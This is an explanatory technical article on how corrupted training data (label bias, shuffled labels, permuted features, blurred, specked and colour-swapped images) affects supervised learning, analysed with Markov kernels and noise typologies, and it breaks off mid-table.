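# Corrupted training data: label bias, shuffled labels, permuted features and damaged images

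## Six ways to corrupt a training set

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to give answers from cases that people have already answered. Each case, called an example, has features, which are the input values, and a label, which is the answer. For a loan applicant, the features might be age and income, and the label whether the applicant repaid. For a photograph, the features might be the brightness of its pixels, and the label the name of the animal in it. When the labels come from a fixed list of classes, the task is called classification. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, divides the life of such a system into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model to minimize a loss function, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the labels. During deployment, the model makes predictions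 for new, unlabeled examples.

The usual measure of success is error on clean test data, which has sound features and correct labels and was not used in training. For a model h and a distribution D of clean examples with features x and label y, the error is the probability that h(x) differs from y when (x, y) is drawn from D. A learning algorithm can't minimise this error directly because nobody has all of D. It minimises the loss on the training set instead, which works as long as the training set resembles D. Corruption breaks this resemblance, so a model can fit a corrupted training set perfectly and still fail on clean data.

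Large training sets rarely come from a single source. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, studied a learner who collects batches of examples from many sources, such as laboratories with different devices or workers on a crowdsourcing site, and has no guarantee that any of them is reliable. The learner also has a reference set, a small number of examples trusted to be clean. The simplest policy is pooled training, which merges all the sources and treats every example as equally reliable. Konstantinov (2022), in *Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis based partly on the same work, points out that classical robust statistics assumes one block of data with some outliers, whereas data from several sources arrive in groups, some clean and some not. This grouping can help reveal faults, because one that looks like ordinary variation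 in a single example can stand out across five hundred examples from the same source.

Three quantities describe how severe the corruption is. The base rate, π, is the fraction of clean examples that belong to class 1. The corrupted share, q, is the fraction of all the data that comes from corrupted sources, and the within-source rate, p, is the fraction of examples altered inside such a source. If half the data come from corrupted sources and a fifth of the examples in each of those sources are altered, then q = 0.5, p = 0.2, and a tenth of all examples are altered.

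### The six corruptions

Konstantinov and Lampert ran their main corruption experiments on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Researchers at their institute, ISTA in Austria, gathered the photographs from Flickr and other public sites in 2016. A table lists yes or no for each kind of animal on 85 attributes, such as colours and habitats, and every photograph gets its labels from its animal's row. This gives 85 separate two-class tasks, such as telling whether the animal is black.

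In each run, they randomly assigned photographs to 60 groups of 500 and kept the remaining 7,322 for testing. One group was the reference set and the other 59 were the sources. They corrupted anywhere from none to all of the sources. In the basic version, they altered every example in a corrupted source (p = 1), and in further runs they altered half or a fifth.

Each photograph first went through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, then reduced the network's output to 100 numbers. The classifier was a simple linear model that used these 100 numbers as its features. Damage can therefore enter in the photograph, before the features are extracted, or afterwards, in the features or the label.

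In the 2019 experiments, label bias means setting every label in a corrupted source to class 1 and leaving the features unchanged. Examples that already belonged to class 1 keep a correct label, so the share of wrong labels is 1 − π, where π is the base rate of class 1.

Shuffling the labels randomly reassigns a source's existing labels among its examples. Konstantinov and Lampert shuffled each corrupted source separately, so each kept its class counts. Some examples get their original label back by chance.

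The third corruption, permuted features, leaves the labels unchanged and reorders the 100 features. A permutation is a fixed rule for reordering, such as "put the third number first, the first number second and the second number third", and the same permutation applies to every example. All the numbers are kept, but they are in the wrong columns. Someone looking through the photographs would not see the fault, because the reordering happens after the features are computed from them.

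The remaining three corruptions change the picture and leave its label correct. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation σ = 6, so a pixel at distance d has weight proportional to exp(−d²/72). A pixel 6 steps away has 61% of the central pixel's weight, one 12 steps away has 14%, and one 18 steps away has about 1%. Blurring removes eyes, whiskers and the texture of fur but leaves large patches of colour.

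To simulate dead pixels, the experimenters set a random 30% of the pixels in each picture to pure black or pure white. The other pixels keep their exact values, whereas blur changes nearly every pixel a little.

The last corruption swaps the red and blue channels. A digital colour picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and the swap exchanges the red and blue values. A blue sky, for example, turns orange. Black, white and grey do not change, because their red and blue values are equal.

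Four pictures are enough to follow all six. Let class 1 mean "black", and let three invented numbers stand for the 100 features.

| | Gorilla | Chimpanzee | Polar bear | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean features | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) |
| Clean label | black | black | not black | not black |
| Label bias: new label | black | black | black | black |
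| Shuffled labels: new label | not black | black | not black | black |
| Permuted features: new features | (0.4, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) |
| Blur: new picture | dark patch, no face | dark patch, no face | pale patch, edges lost in snow | orange patch, no face |
| Dead pixels: new picture | white specks on dark fur | white specks on dark fur | black specks on white fur | black and white specks |
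| Channels exchanged: new picture | fur unchanged | fur unchanged | fur unchanged | fur turns blue |

Label bias made two of the four labels wrong, the polar bear's and the fox's. The shuffle in the table also made two wrong, but it kept two "black" and two "not black" labels, so counting them would not reveal the errors. With only four pictures, one shuffle in six restores every label by chance, but with 500 this almost never happens. In the last three rows, the labels stay correct and the extraction step turns each altered picture into new features. Their values can't be known in advance because they depend on how ResNet-50 processes a smeared gorilla or a blue fox.

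The channel exchange also damages some examples much more than others, and the damage depends on the task. It barely changes an image of a gorilla, and the question "is it black?" might still get the right answer even for a fox turned blue by the exchange. It could matter much more for a question about orange or brown fur.

### How such faults arise

Konstantinov and Lampert chose these corruptions as test cases rather than drawing them from a survey of real faults, but faults similar to several of them have been documented. Crowdsourcing is the obvious source of label bias, because a worker who gives every picture the same label, out of boredom or malice, produces exactly this corruption.

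Medical research has well-measured cases of labels attached to the wrong examples. In *Whose sample is it anyway?* (2016), Toker, Feng and colleagues examined 70 public datasets of human gene activity, comparing each sample's recorded sex with the activity of three genes that work in only one sex. The two disagreed for 83 of 4,160 samples (2%), spread over 32 of the datasets. Each mismatch could have come from a swapped tube or from a clerk recording the patient's sex incorrectly. To distinguish these causes, they looked at four more studies that had all used brain tissue from the same group of people. A wrong record would have produced the same mismatch in every study. Two of the studies had mismatches, but for different people, which points to mix-ups of the samples themselves. The 2% is a minimum, because the test can't detect a swap between two people of the same sex. A later and larger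 survey, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (2021), also found mismatches in 2% of human samples, spread over 52% of studies. Swapping two tubes exchanges their labels without changing the class counts, so this is label shuffling with a very small p.

Feature names can also be attached to the wrong measurements. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, reconstructed several published methods for predicting which cancer patients would respond to which drug. For the drug cisplatin, the published list of genes was off by one row from the measurements it was based on. Sensitive and resistant cells separated clearly only when they plotted the genes one row below those listed, and 41 of the 45 listed genes then matched. A one-row shift is a simple permutation of features. In the training data for another drug,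 doxorubicin, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped. Reversing every label is a different fault from label bias or shuffling. Baggerly and Coombes called these errors simple and added that, in their experience, simple errors are common. Clinical trials were using these predictors to assign patients to treatments at the time.

Ordinary programming mistakes corrupt tables of business data in similar ways. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a model that used people's ages, among other data, to make predictions, though some records had no age. An engineer unfamiliar with the model wrote code that replaced each missing age with zero, the default value for whole numbers in many programming languages. The model then made predictions as if these people were zero years old. This mistake affected data given to a model that had already been trained, but the same code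 could have put the same false ages into a training set. The paper's software library, Jenga, simulates other such mistakes, including values written to the wrong column and durations recorded in milliseconds instead of seconds.

Images can be corrupted without anyone making a mistake. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) trace noise to camera sensors working in low light, and blur to subjects that are moving or out of focus.

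### Test-time corruption, augmentation and poisoning

Most published work on blurred and noisy pictures concerns a different problem, in which the training pictures are clean and the test pictures are damaged. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation pictures. Researchers train a model f on clean pictures and then measure how often f(c(x)) equals y, averaged over the corruptions c. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to train on the damaged pictures. In training-set corruption, c acts on the training examples and the test pictures x are clean. Results do not carry over from one problem to the other, since a model may learn well from clean pictures but fail on blurred ones, or learn from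 partly blurred pictures and do well on sharp ones. Wrong labels have no real counterpart at test time, because a deployed model receives no labels, and mislabelling a test set makes the measurement inaccurate without changing the model.

Data augmentation alters the training set on purpose. Engineers add cropped, mirrored, blurred or noisy copies of pictures so that the model learns to give the same answer despite the change. The change to a single picture can be identical to one of the corruptions above, but the engineer knows which pictures changed and how, can keep the originals, and can stop if the model gets worse. When the source itself is blurred, there are no sharp originals, and the blur may go unnoticed. Augmentation also has limits. In earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, and training on several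 types sometimes reduced its accuracy slightly.

In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies training examples to make the model fail. NIST lists several forms, including backdoor and clean-label attacks. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a pattern in some training examples and later uses it to trigger a wrong prediction. In a clean-label attack, the adversary has no control over the labels. NIST's scope excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. Huang and Lederer (2021) argue in *DeepMoM* that these flaws, which come from measurement errors and unreliable sources, are more common and have received much less study.

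Poisoning is a separate problem because the attacker picks the changes that will hurt a particular learner most, while none of the six corruptions depends on the learner. Motive is a poor guide to the difference, since a bored worker and a saboteur who both answer "black" to everything produce identical data. A method that copes with all six corruptions may still fail against an attacker who alters far fewer examples. The six are also mild compared with other accidental faults. Zhu, Xu and colleagues complain that tests of robustness mostly use random or overly simple corruptions, whereas real faults depend on one another and on the people described, as when values go missing more often for one demographic group. Jenga can imitate some of that by making the chance of an error depend on the value itself or on other columns. The 2019 experiments corrupted sources chosen purely at random.

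Because the corruptions are this simple, three questions about each can be answered exactly: how much it increases error on clean test data, how easily someone can detect it, with the source's data alone or with a reference set for comparison, and how far anyone can correct it, by restoring the examples or by changing the training procedure so that the damage no longer matters. In the experiments, pooled training generally got worse as the number of corrupted sources rose, though not equally for all six corruptions. A corruption that is easy to correct is not necessarily easy to detect. Swapping red and blue again restores the fox perfectly, but only someone who has noticed that the fox is blue would know to do it. All three answers depend on how the corruption changes the distribution of the data. Statisticians describe this change with a Markov kernel, which gives the probability that a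 clean example becomes each possible corrupted one.

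## What each corruption changes in the distribution of the data

Take one source of 500 photographs and keep a single feature of each, whether its central pixel is dark or pale. The label still records whether the animal is black. With invented counts, the clean source might look like this:

| | Black | Not black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Pale | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 |

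Dividing the four inner counts by 500 gives the joint distribution, which is the share of each combination of feature and label. For example, dark photographs of black animals make up 36% of the source. The totals give the two marginal distributions, each of which describes one variable regardless of the other. The input marginal is 48% dark and 52% pale. The label marginal is 40% black and 60% not black, so the base rate π is 0.4.

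A conditional distribution describes a single row or column. Of the 240 dark photographs, 180 show black animals, so the probability of "black" given "dark" is 75%. Given "pale", it is 20 in 260, or 8%. This difference between the rows is the only link between feature and label that a classifier can use. The rule "dark means black" is right for 420 of the 500 photographs. If both rows had the same share of black animals, the feature and the label would be independent, and no rule based on the pixel could beat always giving the more common answer.

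The marginals do not determine the joint distribution. A table with 96 dark photographs of black animals instead of 180 can have the same four totals, with black animals making up 40% of each row. A fault can therefore completely remove the link between the two variables without changing any total.

### Corruption as a matrix of probabilities

If a feature or label can take only finitely many values, its Markov kernel is a stochastic matrix: a grid of probabilities with one column per clean value and one row per corrupted value, each column summing to 1. (Some books use rows instead.) For label bias the matrix is:

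| | Clean label "black" | Clean label "not black" |
|---|---|---|
| New label "black" | 1 | 1 |
| New label "not black" | 0 | 0 |

For shuffled labels, both columns are 0.4 and 0.6. Whatever the old label was, the new one comes from the source's own labels, 40% of which are "black".

Kernels can also act on features. One that swaps dark and pale has the columns (0, 1) and (1, 0). Now suppose the central pixel goes dead with probability 0.3, turning black or white equally often. A dark pixel then stays dark with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 and becomes pale with probability 0.15. A pale pixel likewise stays pale with probability 0.85 and becomes dark with probability 0.15.

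Multiplying the kernel by the clean distribution gives the corrupted distribution. With dead pixels, the expected number of dark photographs labelled "black" is 0.85 × 180 + 0.15 × 20 = 156. The same method gives the other counts.

| | Dark, "black" | Dark, "not black" | Pale, "black" | Pale, "not black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 180 | 60 | 20 | 240 |
| Label bias | 240 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels, on average | 96 | 144 | 104 | 156 |
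| Dark and pale exchanged | 20 | 240 | 180 | 60 |
| Dead pixels, on average | 156 | 87 | 44 | 213 |

Swapping dark and pale represents permuted features and swapped colour channels, which also rearrange the inputs one to one. Blur has no row because it mixes neighbouring pixels, and this example has only one pixel.

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. It is 0.38 bits in the clean table, and the exchange doesn't change it. Dead pixels reduce it to 0.17 bits, and label bias and shuffling each reduce it to zero.

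### Which variable changes, and on what the change depends

Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, used kernels to organize the many kinds of corruption in the literature into one system. They define corruption as any change to the loss function, to the set of predictors the learner may choose from, or to the distribution of the data. Most of the paper concerns changes to the distribution, specifically those produced by a Markov kernel, which they call Markovian.

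They sort these kernels by which variable changes and which variables the change depends on. (They call features "attributes". In Animals with Attributes 2 the attributes supply the labels, so "features" is the safer word here.) Six basic types come out, and most have a familiar name:

| | Depends on its own old value | Depends only on the other variable | Depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels change | class-conditional noise | instance-dependent noise | instance- and label-dependent noise |
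| Features change | attribute noise | style transfer | adversarial noise |

Choosing one cell from each row gives nine ways to change labels and features together. Iacovissi and colleagues drop two because both changes depend on the same single variable and the combined kernel ignores the other variable. They call the remaining seven "one-step" corruptions. They put any kernel that does not split into a label part and a feature part in this way into a separate class.

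In their worked example, the recorded label depends on both race and the true label. A court wants to predict who will reoffend, but its records show only who was rearrested. Suppose that half of 20 black people and half of 20 white people reoffend. Suppose also that police fail to rearrest a tenth of the black reoffenders and a fifth of the white ones, and never arrest anyone who did not reoffend. The records then show 9 rearrests among the black people and 8 among the white people, so the recorded rates are 45% and 40%, although the true rate is 50% in both groups. A kernel that depended only on the true label could not produce this gap, because it would give all reoffenders the same chance of being recorded as rearrested.

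### What "exhaustive" means

Iacovissi and colleagues prove that their classification is exhaustive, meaning that for any clean distribution P and any corrupted distribution P′ over the same kind of examples, some kernel in the classification turns P into P′. The proof uses couplings, which are joint distributions of clean and corrupted examples with P and P′ as marginals. Each coupling corresponds to a kernel.

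At least one coupling always exists, because a kernel can ignore the clean example and draw a new one from P′. The guarantee is therefore weaker than "exhaustive" suggests. The kernel need not describe how the data was actually corrupted, and usually many kernels lead from P to the same P′. The separate class for kernels that do not split also covers everything the seven one-step types miss.

Selection bias is one of two well-known kinds of corruption that show the difference between matching a distribution and describing the process that produced it. Suppose a collector loses half of the pale photographs at random, which leaves counts of 180, 60, 10 and 120. The share of each dark combination is multiplied by 1.35, and the share of each pale one by 0.68. The natural way to describe this is to give each clean example a weight. These weights can't form a kernel, because each column of a kernel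 must sum to 1, which means that every clean example must become some example in the corrupted data, and the lost photographs don't. A kernel that turned some pale photographs into dark ones could give the right shares, but no photograph changed in that way.

Iacovissi and colleagues therefore call selection bias non-Markovian under its classical definition, which uses weights. They found a second definition in the same textbook chapter, based on the distribution of the examples that pass a selection step. This definition has a Markovian form, but they warn that the two are not equivalent.

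The other exception is called mutually contaminated distributions, in which each corrupted class is a mixture of the clean classes. In learning from positive and unlabelled data, for example, one set holds only photographs of black animals and the other holds a mixture. The model's matrix gives the fraction of each set that comes from each clean class, so it maps the corrupted label back to the clean one. The model also doesn't specify the size of each set. A kernel has to map in the other direction, from a complete clean example to a corrupted one. As with selection bias, some kernel connects the clean and corrupted distributions, but it is not the model that researchers originally defined.

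### Changed losses and changed predictors

Corrupted labels and corrupted features affect training differently, and a short calculation shows why. Write ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss when a model h sees features x and the correct label is y. Let λ(y′ | y) be the probability that label y becomes y′. The average loss on the corrupted data is then

E[ℓ(h(x), y′)] = E[Σ λ(y′ | y) ℓ(h(x), y′)],

where the sum runs over the possible new labels y′ and the right-hand average is over clean examples. The sum depends only on the prediction h(x) and the clean label y. It is therefore a loss function too, and training on corrupted labels amounts to training on clean labels with this different loss. If the label noise also depends on the features, the new loss depends on x as well, but the set of predictors stays the same.

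Both label corruptions change the expected loss, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. Under label bias, the loss is 0 for "black" and 1 for "not black" for every photograph. Under shuffling with π = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 for "black" and 0.4 for "not black", again for every photograph. In both cases the loss no longer depends on the clean label, so a learner can do no better than give the same answer for every photograph. If only a fifth of the labels are shuffled, the clean label matters again. For a black animal, the expected loss is then 0.12 for "black" and 0.88 for "not black".

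Now let the features change instead, with τ(x′ | x) the probability that x becomes x′. The average loss on the corrupted data is

E[ℓ(h(x′), y)] = E[Σ τ(x′ | x) ℓ(h(x′), y)],

and here the kernel acts inside the model. If the corruption is a fixed rule f, such as a permutation, the right-hand side is the average of ℓ(h(f(x)), y) over clean examples. The learner is in effect choosing among the composite predictors h(f(x)) rather than among the predictors h(x). For a random corruption the expression also averages over the possible outcomes, and Iacovissi and colleagues show that the effects on the loss and on the predictors then generally can't be separated. A 2024 preprint of their paper gave only a negative result on repairing such damage through the loss. The 2026 version adds correction formulas under weaker requirements, though it does not offer them as a practical tool.

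The four feature and image corruptions differ greatly in how much they change the set of predictors. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so permuting the features has the same effect as permuting the weights. The set of linear predictors therefore stays the same, and a model trained on a permuted source can reach the same error on that source as a clean model would on clean data. But that model can perform poorly on clean features. In the one-pixel example, a learner trained after the exchange would predict black when the pixel is pale and misclassify 420 of 500 clean photographs.

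Swapping red and blue is an equally simple rearrangement, but in the 2019 experiments it happened before the pictures went through a fixed network, ResNet-50. A linear function of the network's output for a swapped picture is generally not a linear function of its output for the original, so the swap changes what a linear model can express, although it destroys nothing in the picture. Blur directly restricts the set of available predictors, because each one must give the same answer for two photographs that look identical once blurred.

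These equations compare averages over whole distributions. They assume that the kernel is known, and they leave out the errors that come from a finite sample. Iacovissi and colleagues list both as limitations.

### The six corruptions compared

The table shows the result when every example in a source is altered (p = 1). The last three rows describe the images before the network extracts features from them.

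| Corruption | Input marginal | Label marginal | Link between input and label | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | same | changes to 100% class 1 | gone | no |
| Shuffled labels | same | same | gone | only with a record of the shuffle |
| Permuted features | changes | same | survives in full | yes |
| Blur | changes | same | weaker | in part |
| Dead pixels | changes | same | weaker | the distribution, but not each picture |
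| Red and blue swapped | changes | same | survives in full | yes |

The first two corruptions change only the labels, and the other four change only the features. This explains every "same" in the table except the label marginal under shuffling, which stays the same because shuffling doesn't change the class counts.

Label bias changes the label marginal unless every example already belongs to class 1. A permutation changes the input marginal unless the features are statistically interchangeable, which is unlikely after principal component analysis because it orders the features by decreasing variance.

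Label bias and shuffling both remove the link between photograph and label. Label bias gives every photograph the same label, and shuffling assigns labels without regard to what the photographs show. For the other four corruptions, the strength of the link depends on whether different inputs stay different. A permutation and a channel swap both keep them different, so the original input x can be recovered from the corrupted input x′ if the rule is known, and x′ carries as much information about the label as x did.

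In theory, Gaussian blur loses no information, because it is a one-to-one operation on a continuous image with exact brightness values. It reduces the contrast of every pattern, and fine patterns lose the most. With σ = 6 pixels, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep less than a thousandth of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 24 pixels keep 29%. An ordinary digital picture stores brightness in 256 whole-number steps, so rounding removes the finer stripes. Photographs that differed only in such detail become identical, and the label information in that detail is lost. Dead pixels lose information more directly, because 30% of the values are missing.

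"Reversible" can mean that each example can be restored, or only that the clean distribution can be worked out from the corrupted one. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) calls a kernel "reconstructible" in the second sense, when a linear map undoes its effect on distributions. The dead-pixel kernel in the one-pixel example is reconstructible. The inverse of its matrix has the entries 0.85/0.7 = 1.21 and −0.15/0.7 = −0.21, and applying it to the corrupted counts gives (0.85 × 156 − 0.15 × 44)/0.7 = 180, the clean count of dark photographs of black animals. Because some of its entries are negative, the inverse is not a Markov kernel, so no procedure can apply it photograph by photograph, and nobody can tell which of the pale pixels were once dark.

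Label noise is usually reconstructible as well, and the 2015 paper mentions only a few "pathological" exceptions. Full label bias and full shuffling are two of them. The two columns of each matrix are identical, so "black" and "not black" produce the same distribution of recorded labels and cannot be separated afterwards. If the corruption affects only a fraction p of the labels, the columns differ by 1 − p and the matrix has an inverse. Applying the inverse magnifies random errors in the counts by up to roughly 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 when a fifth of the labels are affected and 2 when half are.

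Unlike label bias, a shuffle can be reversed with a record of where each label went, but that record would hold about as much information as the labels themselves. Identifying one of the possible arrangements of 200 "black" and 300 "not black" labels takes about 481 bits, nearly one bit per photograph, and every further shuffled source would need its own record. A permutation of 100 features takes about 525 bits to specify, but the same specification applies to any number of photographs.

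All these results apply to a single source, and merging sources can destroy information that each source preserves. Merging 500 clean photographs from the one-pixel example with 500 in which dark and pale are swapped gives 200 dark photographs labelled "black" and 300 labelled "not black", with the same counts for pale photographs. Brightness no longer predicts the label in the merged data, although either source alone would have been enough to learn from. This is an extreme case, because the feature has only two values and the sources are equally large. With 100 features, a permutation would rarely cancel the link between features and label completely.

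How a corruption is classified also depends on where the input is measured. Swapping red and blue depends only on the picture. But the classifier receives 100 numbers, and two photographs with nearly the same numbers before the swap may have quite different numbers after it if one animal is brown and the other grey. The label can help predict which colour the animal is, so the same corruption can depend on both features and label when the input is measured as those 100 numbers. It then belongs in a different cell of the typology.

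### Shuffling makes the labels depend on one another

The matrix for shuffled labels is slightly inaccurate because a kernel acts on each example separately, as if every photograph drew a new label independently with a 40% chance of "black". The number of "black" labels in a source of 500 photographs would then vary from one corruption to the next, typically by about 11 either way, but a real shuffle always leaves exactly 200. If one photograph receives a "black" label, 199 are left for the other 499, so the chance that any one of them is also "black" falls from 40% to 39.9%.

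The difference hardly matters for a source this large, but it does for small ones. In a source of four photographs with two "black" labels, the chance falls from 50% to 33%. Konstantinov and Lampert assume in their theory that the examples in each source are drawn independently from that source's distribution, so their shuffled sources depart slightly from the theory.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, allows for this kind of dependence by letting a faulty source deliver its whole sample at once, so the corruption of one example may depend on the others. A random shuffle causes only a mild form of this dependence and leaves the examples exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally probable. Losing exchangeability can do more harm. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*,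 found that corruptions which look helpful can break optimal learning algorithms that rely on exchangeability. Algorithms based on uniform convergence, which rely on every predictor's measured error being close to its true error, kept their guarantees.

### Noise at random and not at random

An older scheme classifies label noise by what the errors depend on. It is based on Donald Rubin's categories for missing data, which are missing completely at random, missing at random and missing not at random. The corresponding terms for labels are noisy completely at random (NCAR), noisy at random (NAR) and noisy not at random (NNAR).

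Researchers draw the boundaries between NCAR, NAR and NNAR differently, and Diochnos notes that this three-way division is not universally accepted. Diochnos uses NCAR for errors that depend on neither the features nor the correct label, NAR for errors that depend on either but are otherwise random, and NNAR for errors an adversary chooses. Frénay and Verleysen, who introduced the terms for labels, also count random errors as NNAR if their probability depends on the features even within a class. If tired annotators mislabel dark brown animals more often than others, the errors are NAR for Diochnos and NNAR for Frénay and Verleysen.

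The two label corruptions are hard to classify even under one convention. Judged by their error rates, both are class-conditional noise, which Diochnos puts under NAR. After a full shuffle with π = 0.4, a black animal gets the wrong label 60% of the time and any other animal 40% of the time. The gap is wider for label bias, which has error rates of 0% and 100%. But a shuffled label doesn't depend on the photograph at all, which suggests NCAR.

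Theorists usually require the two error rates of class-conditional noise to add up to less than 1. A full shuffle (0.6 + 0.4 = 1) and full label bias (0 + 1 = 1) both just fail this requirement. If the corruption is applied to only a fraction p of the labels, the sum is p in both cases. Requiring a sum below 1 is the same condition as before, because the columns of the matrix differ by 1 minus the sum of the error rates.

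The names can also be confusing. Diochnos uses "random classification noise" to mean flipping every label with the same probability, below one half. Iacovissi and colleagues list it as a kernel with no input, which taken literally would mean drawing a new label without regard to the old one, as in a full shuffle.

NCAR, NAR and NNAR describe label noise, so they do not naturally cover permuted features or damaged images. They do indicate whether an adversary is involved, which a kernel's type does not. The 2026 typology covers both features and labels, so it is better for comparing the six corruptions.

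### Cases outside the six

The six corruptions are a sample of simple cases, not a complete taxonomy with separate categories. A source can have more than one at once, such as blurred pictures and shuffled labels. The six also cover only two of the typology's six basic types. Label bias and shuffling change labels without regard to the features, and the other four change features or pictures without regard to the labels. The list includes no joint corruptions.

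The most important omission is label noise that depends on the instance. People more often mislabel animals that are hard to tell apart, so errors concentrate near the boundary between classes. Theorists use two standard models of this. In Massart noise, the error rate can vary between instances but stays below a fixed limit under one half. In Tsybakov noise, the rate can come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that such instances are rare enough. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that label errors do not depend on the features once the correct label is given, and notes that this assumption is still common.

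The list also omits missing values. A kernel can easily represent them by adding "missing" to the values a feature may take. The type of kernel depends on why the values are missing. The simplest type is enough for a sensor that fails at random, but if a clinic records a test result only for patients already diagnosed, the kernel must depend on the label. Zhu and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), include such dependence from the start. They draw a graph of which variables influence each error, then use a pattern to determine which records the corruption affects. The framework also covers label errors confined to one group of people and records that are missing entirely.

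Duplicates don't fit naturally into a per-example kernel. If one photograph appears ten times, every copy may be correct, and only the photograph's weight in the training set is wrong. This is selection bias in the opposite direction, with some examples counting too much instead of too little. The copies are also completely dependent, so ten contain no more information than one.

The list of six also does not include reversing every label, as happened in the doxorubicin data that Baggerly and Coombes examined. Both label corruptions on the list destroy the link between inputs and labels when they affect a whole source, which might suggest that wrong labels always do. Reversing every label loses no information. Its matrix has the columns (0, 1) and (1, 0), and reversing the labels again restores them all.

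The four feature and image corruptions can never strengthen the link between input and label, because none of them depends on the label. Damage that depends on the label can strengthen it. If every photograph of a black animal came from a camera with a blurred lens and all the others from a sharp one, blur alone would reveal the label. A model could then reach almost perfect accuracy on the corrupted source by recognising blur, without learning anything about black animals.

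## Label bias and shuffled labels

Label bias and shuffling both remove any link between photographs and labels when they affect a whole source, but they cause different mistakes in pooled training. A source with label bias pushes the learner towards class 1, while a shuffled source pushes it towards the more common class, or towards neither if the classes are equally common.

Suppose that k of a source's m labels are 1, and let π = k/m. Label bias sets every label to 1, so it makes a fraction 1 − π of the labels wrong. If shuffling makes all orderings of the labels equally likely, a class-1 example receives a 0 with probability (m − k)/m, and a class-0 example receives a 1 with probability k/m. The expected number of wrong labels is therefore k(m − k)/m + (m − k)k/m = 2k(m − k)/m, which is a fraction 2π(1 − π) of the labels. In the source with 200 black animals among 500, label bias makes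 300 labels wrong and shuffling makes 240 wrong on average.

| Base rate π | Labels changed by label bias | Labels changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |

Label bias changes more labels than shuffling when class 1 is rare, and fewer when it is common. On average, shuffling changes at most half of the labels. It also keeps the total number of 1s fixed, so as many class-1 examples lose their 1 as class-0 examples gain one.

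### Other meanings of "label bias"

In fairness research, "label bias" usually means prejudice in the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the term for labels that are systematically wrong in ways that differ between sensitive groups. The paper also gives a broader definition that covers systematic errors tied to a particular annotator, tool or protocol. A bored worker who answers "black" to everything fits the broader definition. The 2019 corruption is unrelated to social groups because the experimenters picked the corrupted sources at random.

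An experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) closely resembles the 2019 corruption. It relabels a fraction f of the positive examples from a disadvantaged group as negative. At f = 1, every example in the group is labeled negative, as if the group were a source whose labels had all been set to class 0.

The harm then falls on that group. Write η(x) for the probability that a clean example with features x belongs to class 1. In the one-pixel example, η is 0.75 for a dark pixel and 0.08 for a pale one. If a fraction f of the disadvantaged group's positives are relabelled as negative, the positive rate in its training labels falls to (1 − f)η(x). A learner that can identify the group from the features then predicts "positive" for its members only if η(x) exceeds 1/(2(1 − f)). Relabelling a fifth of the positives raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. Relabelling half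 of them raises it to 1, so no member gets a positive prediction. Real learners are less exact, but in the experiment even weak label bias had a sizeable effect on fairness, measured by comparing how many true positives the model found in each group. The effect was larger than that of having too few examples from the group.

Some authors use "bias" for any noise with a fixed pattern. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which also experiments on Animals with Attributes 2, models "systematic labeling biases" by moving labels from class i to class i + 1, and from the last class to the first. With only two classes, this rule moves labels in both directions at the same rate, so it favours neither class.

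Two other uses of "label bias" describe models instead of data. In sequence labelling, such as tagging the parts of speech in a sentence, the "label bias problem" is that certain models give too little weight to the input when few labels can come next. In work on large language models, label bias often means that a model favours some answers whatever the question.

### Coin tosses and flips

Random relabelling, unlike shuffling, draws each label independently. If a fair coin decides every label, about half the labels will be wrong whatever the base rate, and the class counts will move towards an even split. The source with 200 black animals would end up with about 250 "black" labels, while a shuffle would leave 200. A coin that lands on "black" 40% of the time comes much closer to a shuffle.

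Flipping turns a label into its opposite with some probability ρ, so the new label depends on the old one. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, use the fact that, for ρ below one half, this has the same effect as replacing a random share 2ρ of the labels with fair coin tosses, because each toss has an even chance of giving back the original label. For example, flipping a quarter of the labels is the same as tossing a coin for half of them.

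Class-dependent flipping flips labels at rate ρ₁ in class 1 and ρ₀ in class 0. After pooling, label bias and shuffled labels both take this form, if we ignore the slight dependence between labels in a shuffle.

| Corruption of a share q of the data | ρ₁: class 1 recorded as 0 | ρ₀: class 0 recorded as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 0 | q |
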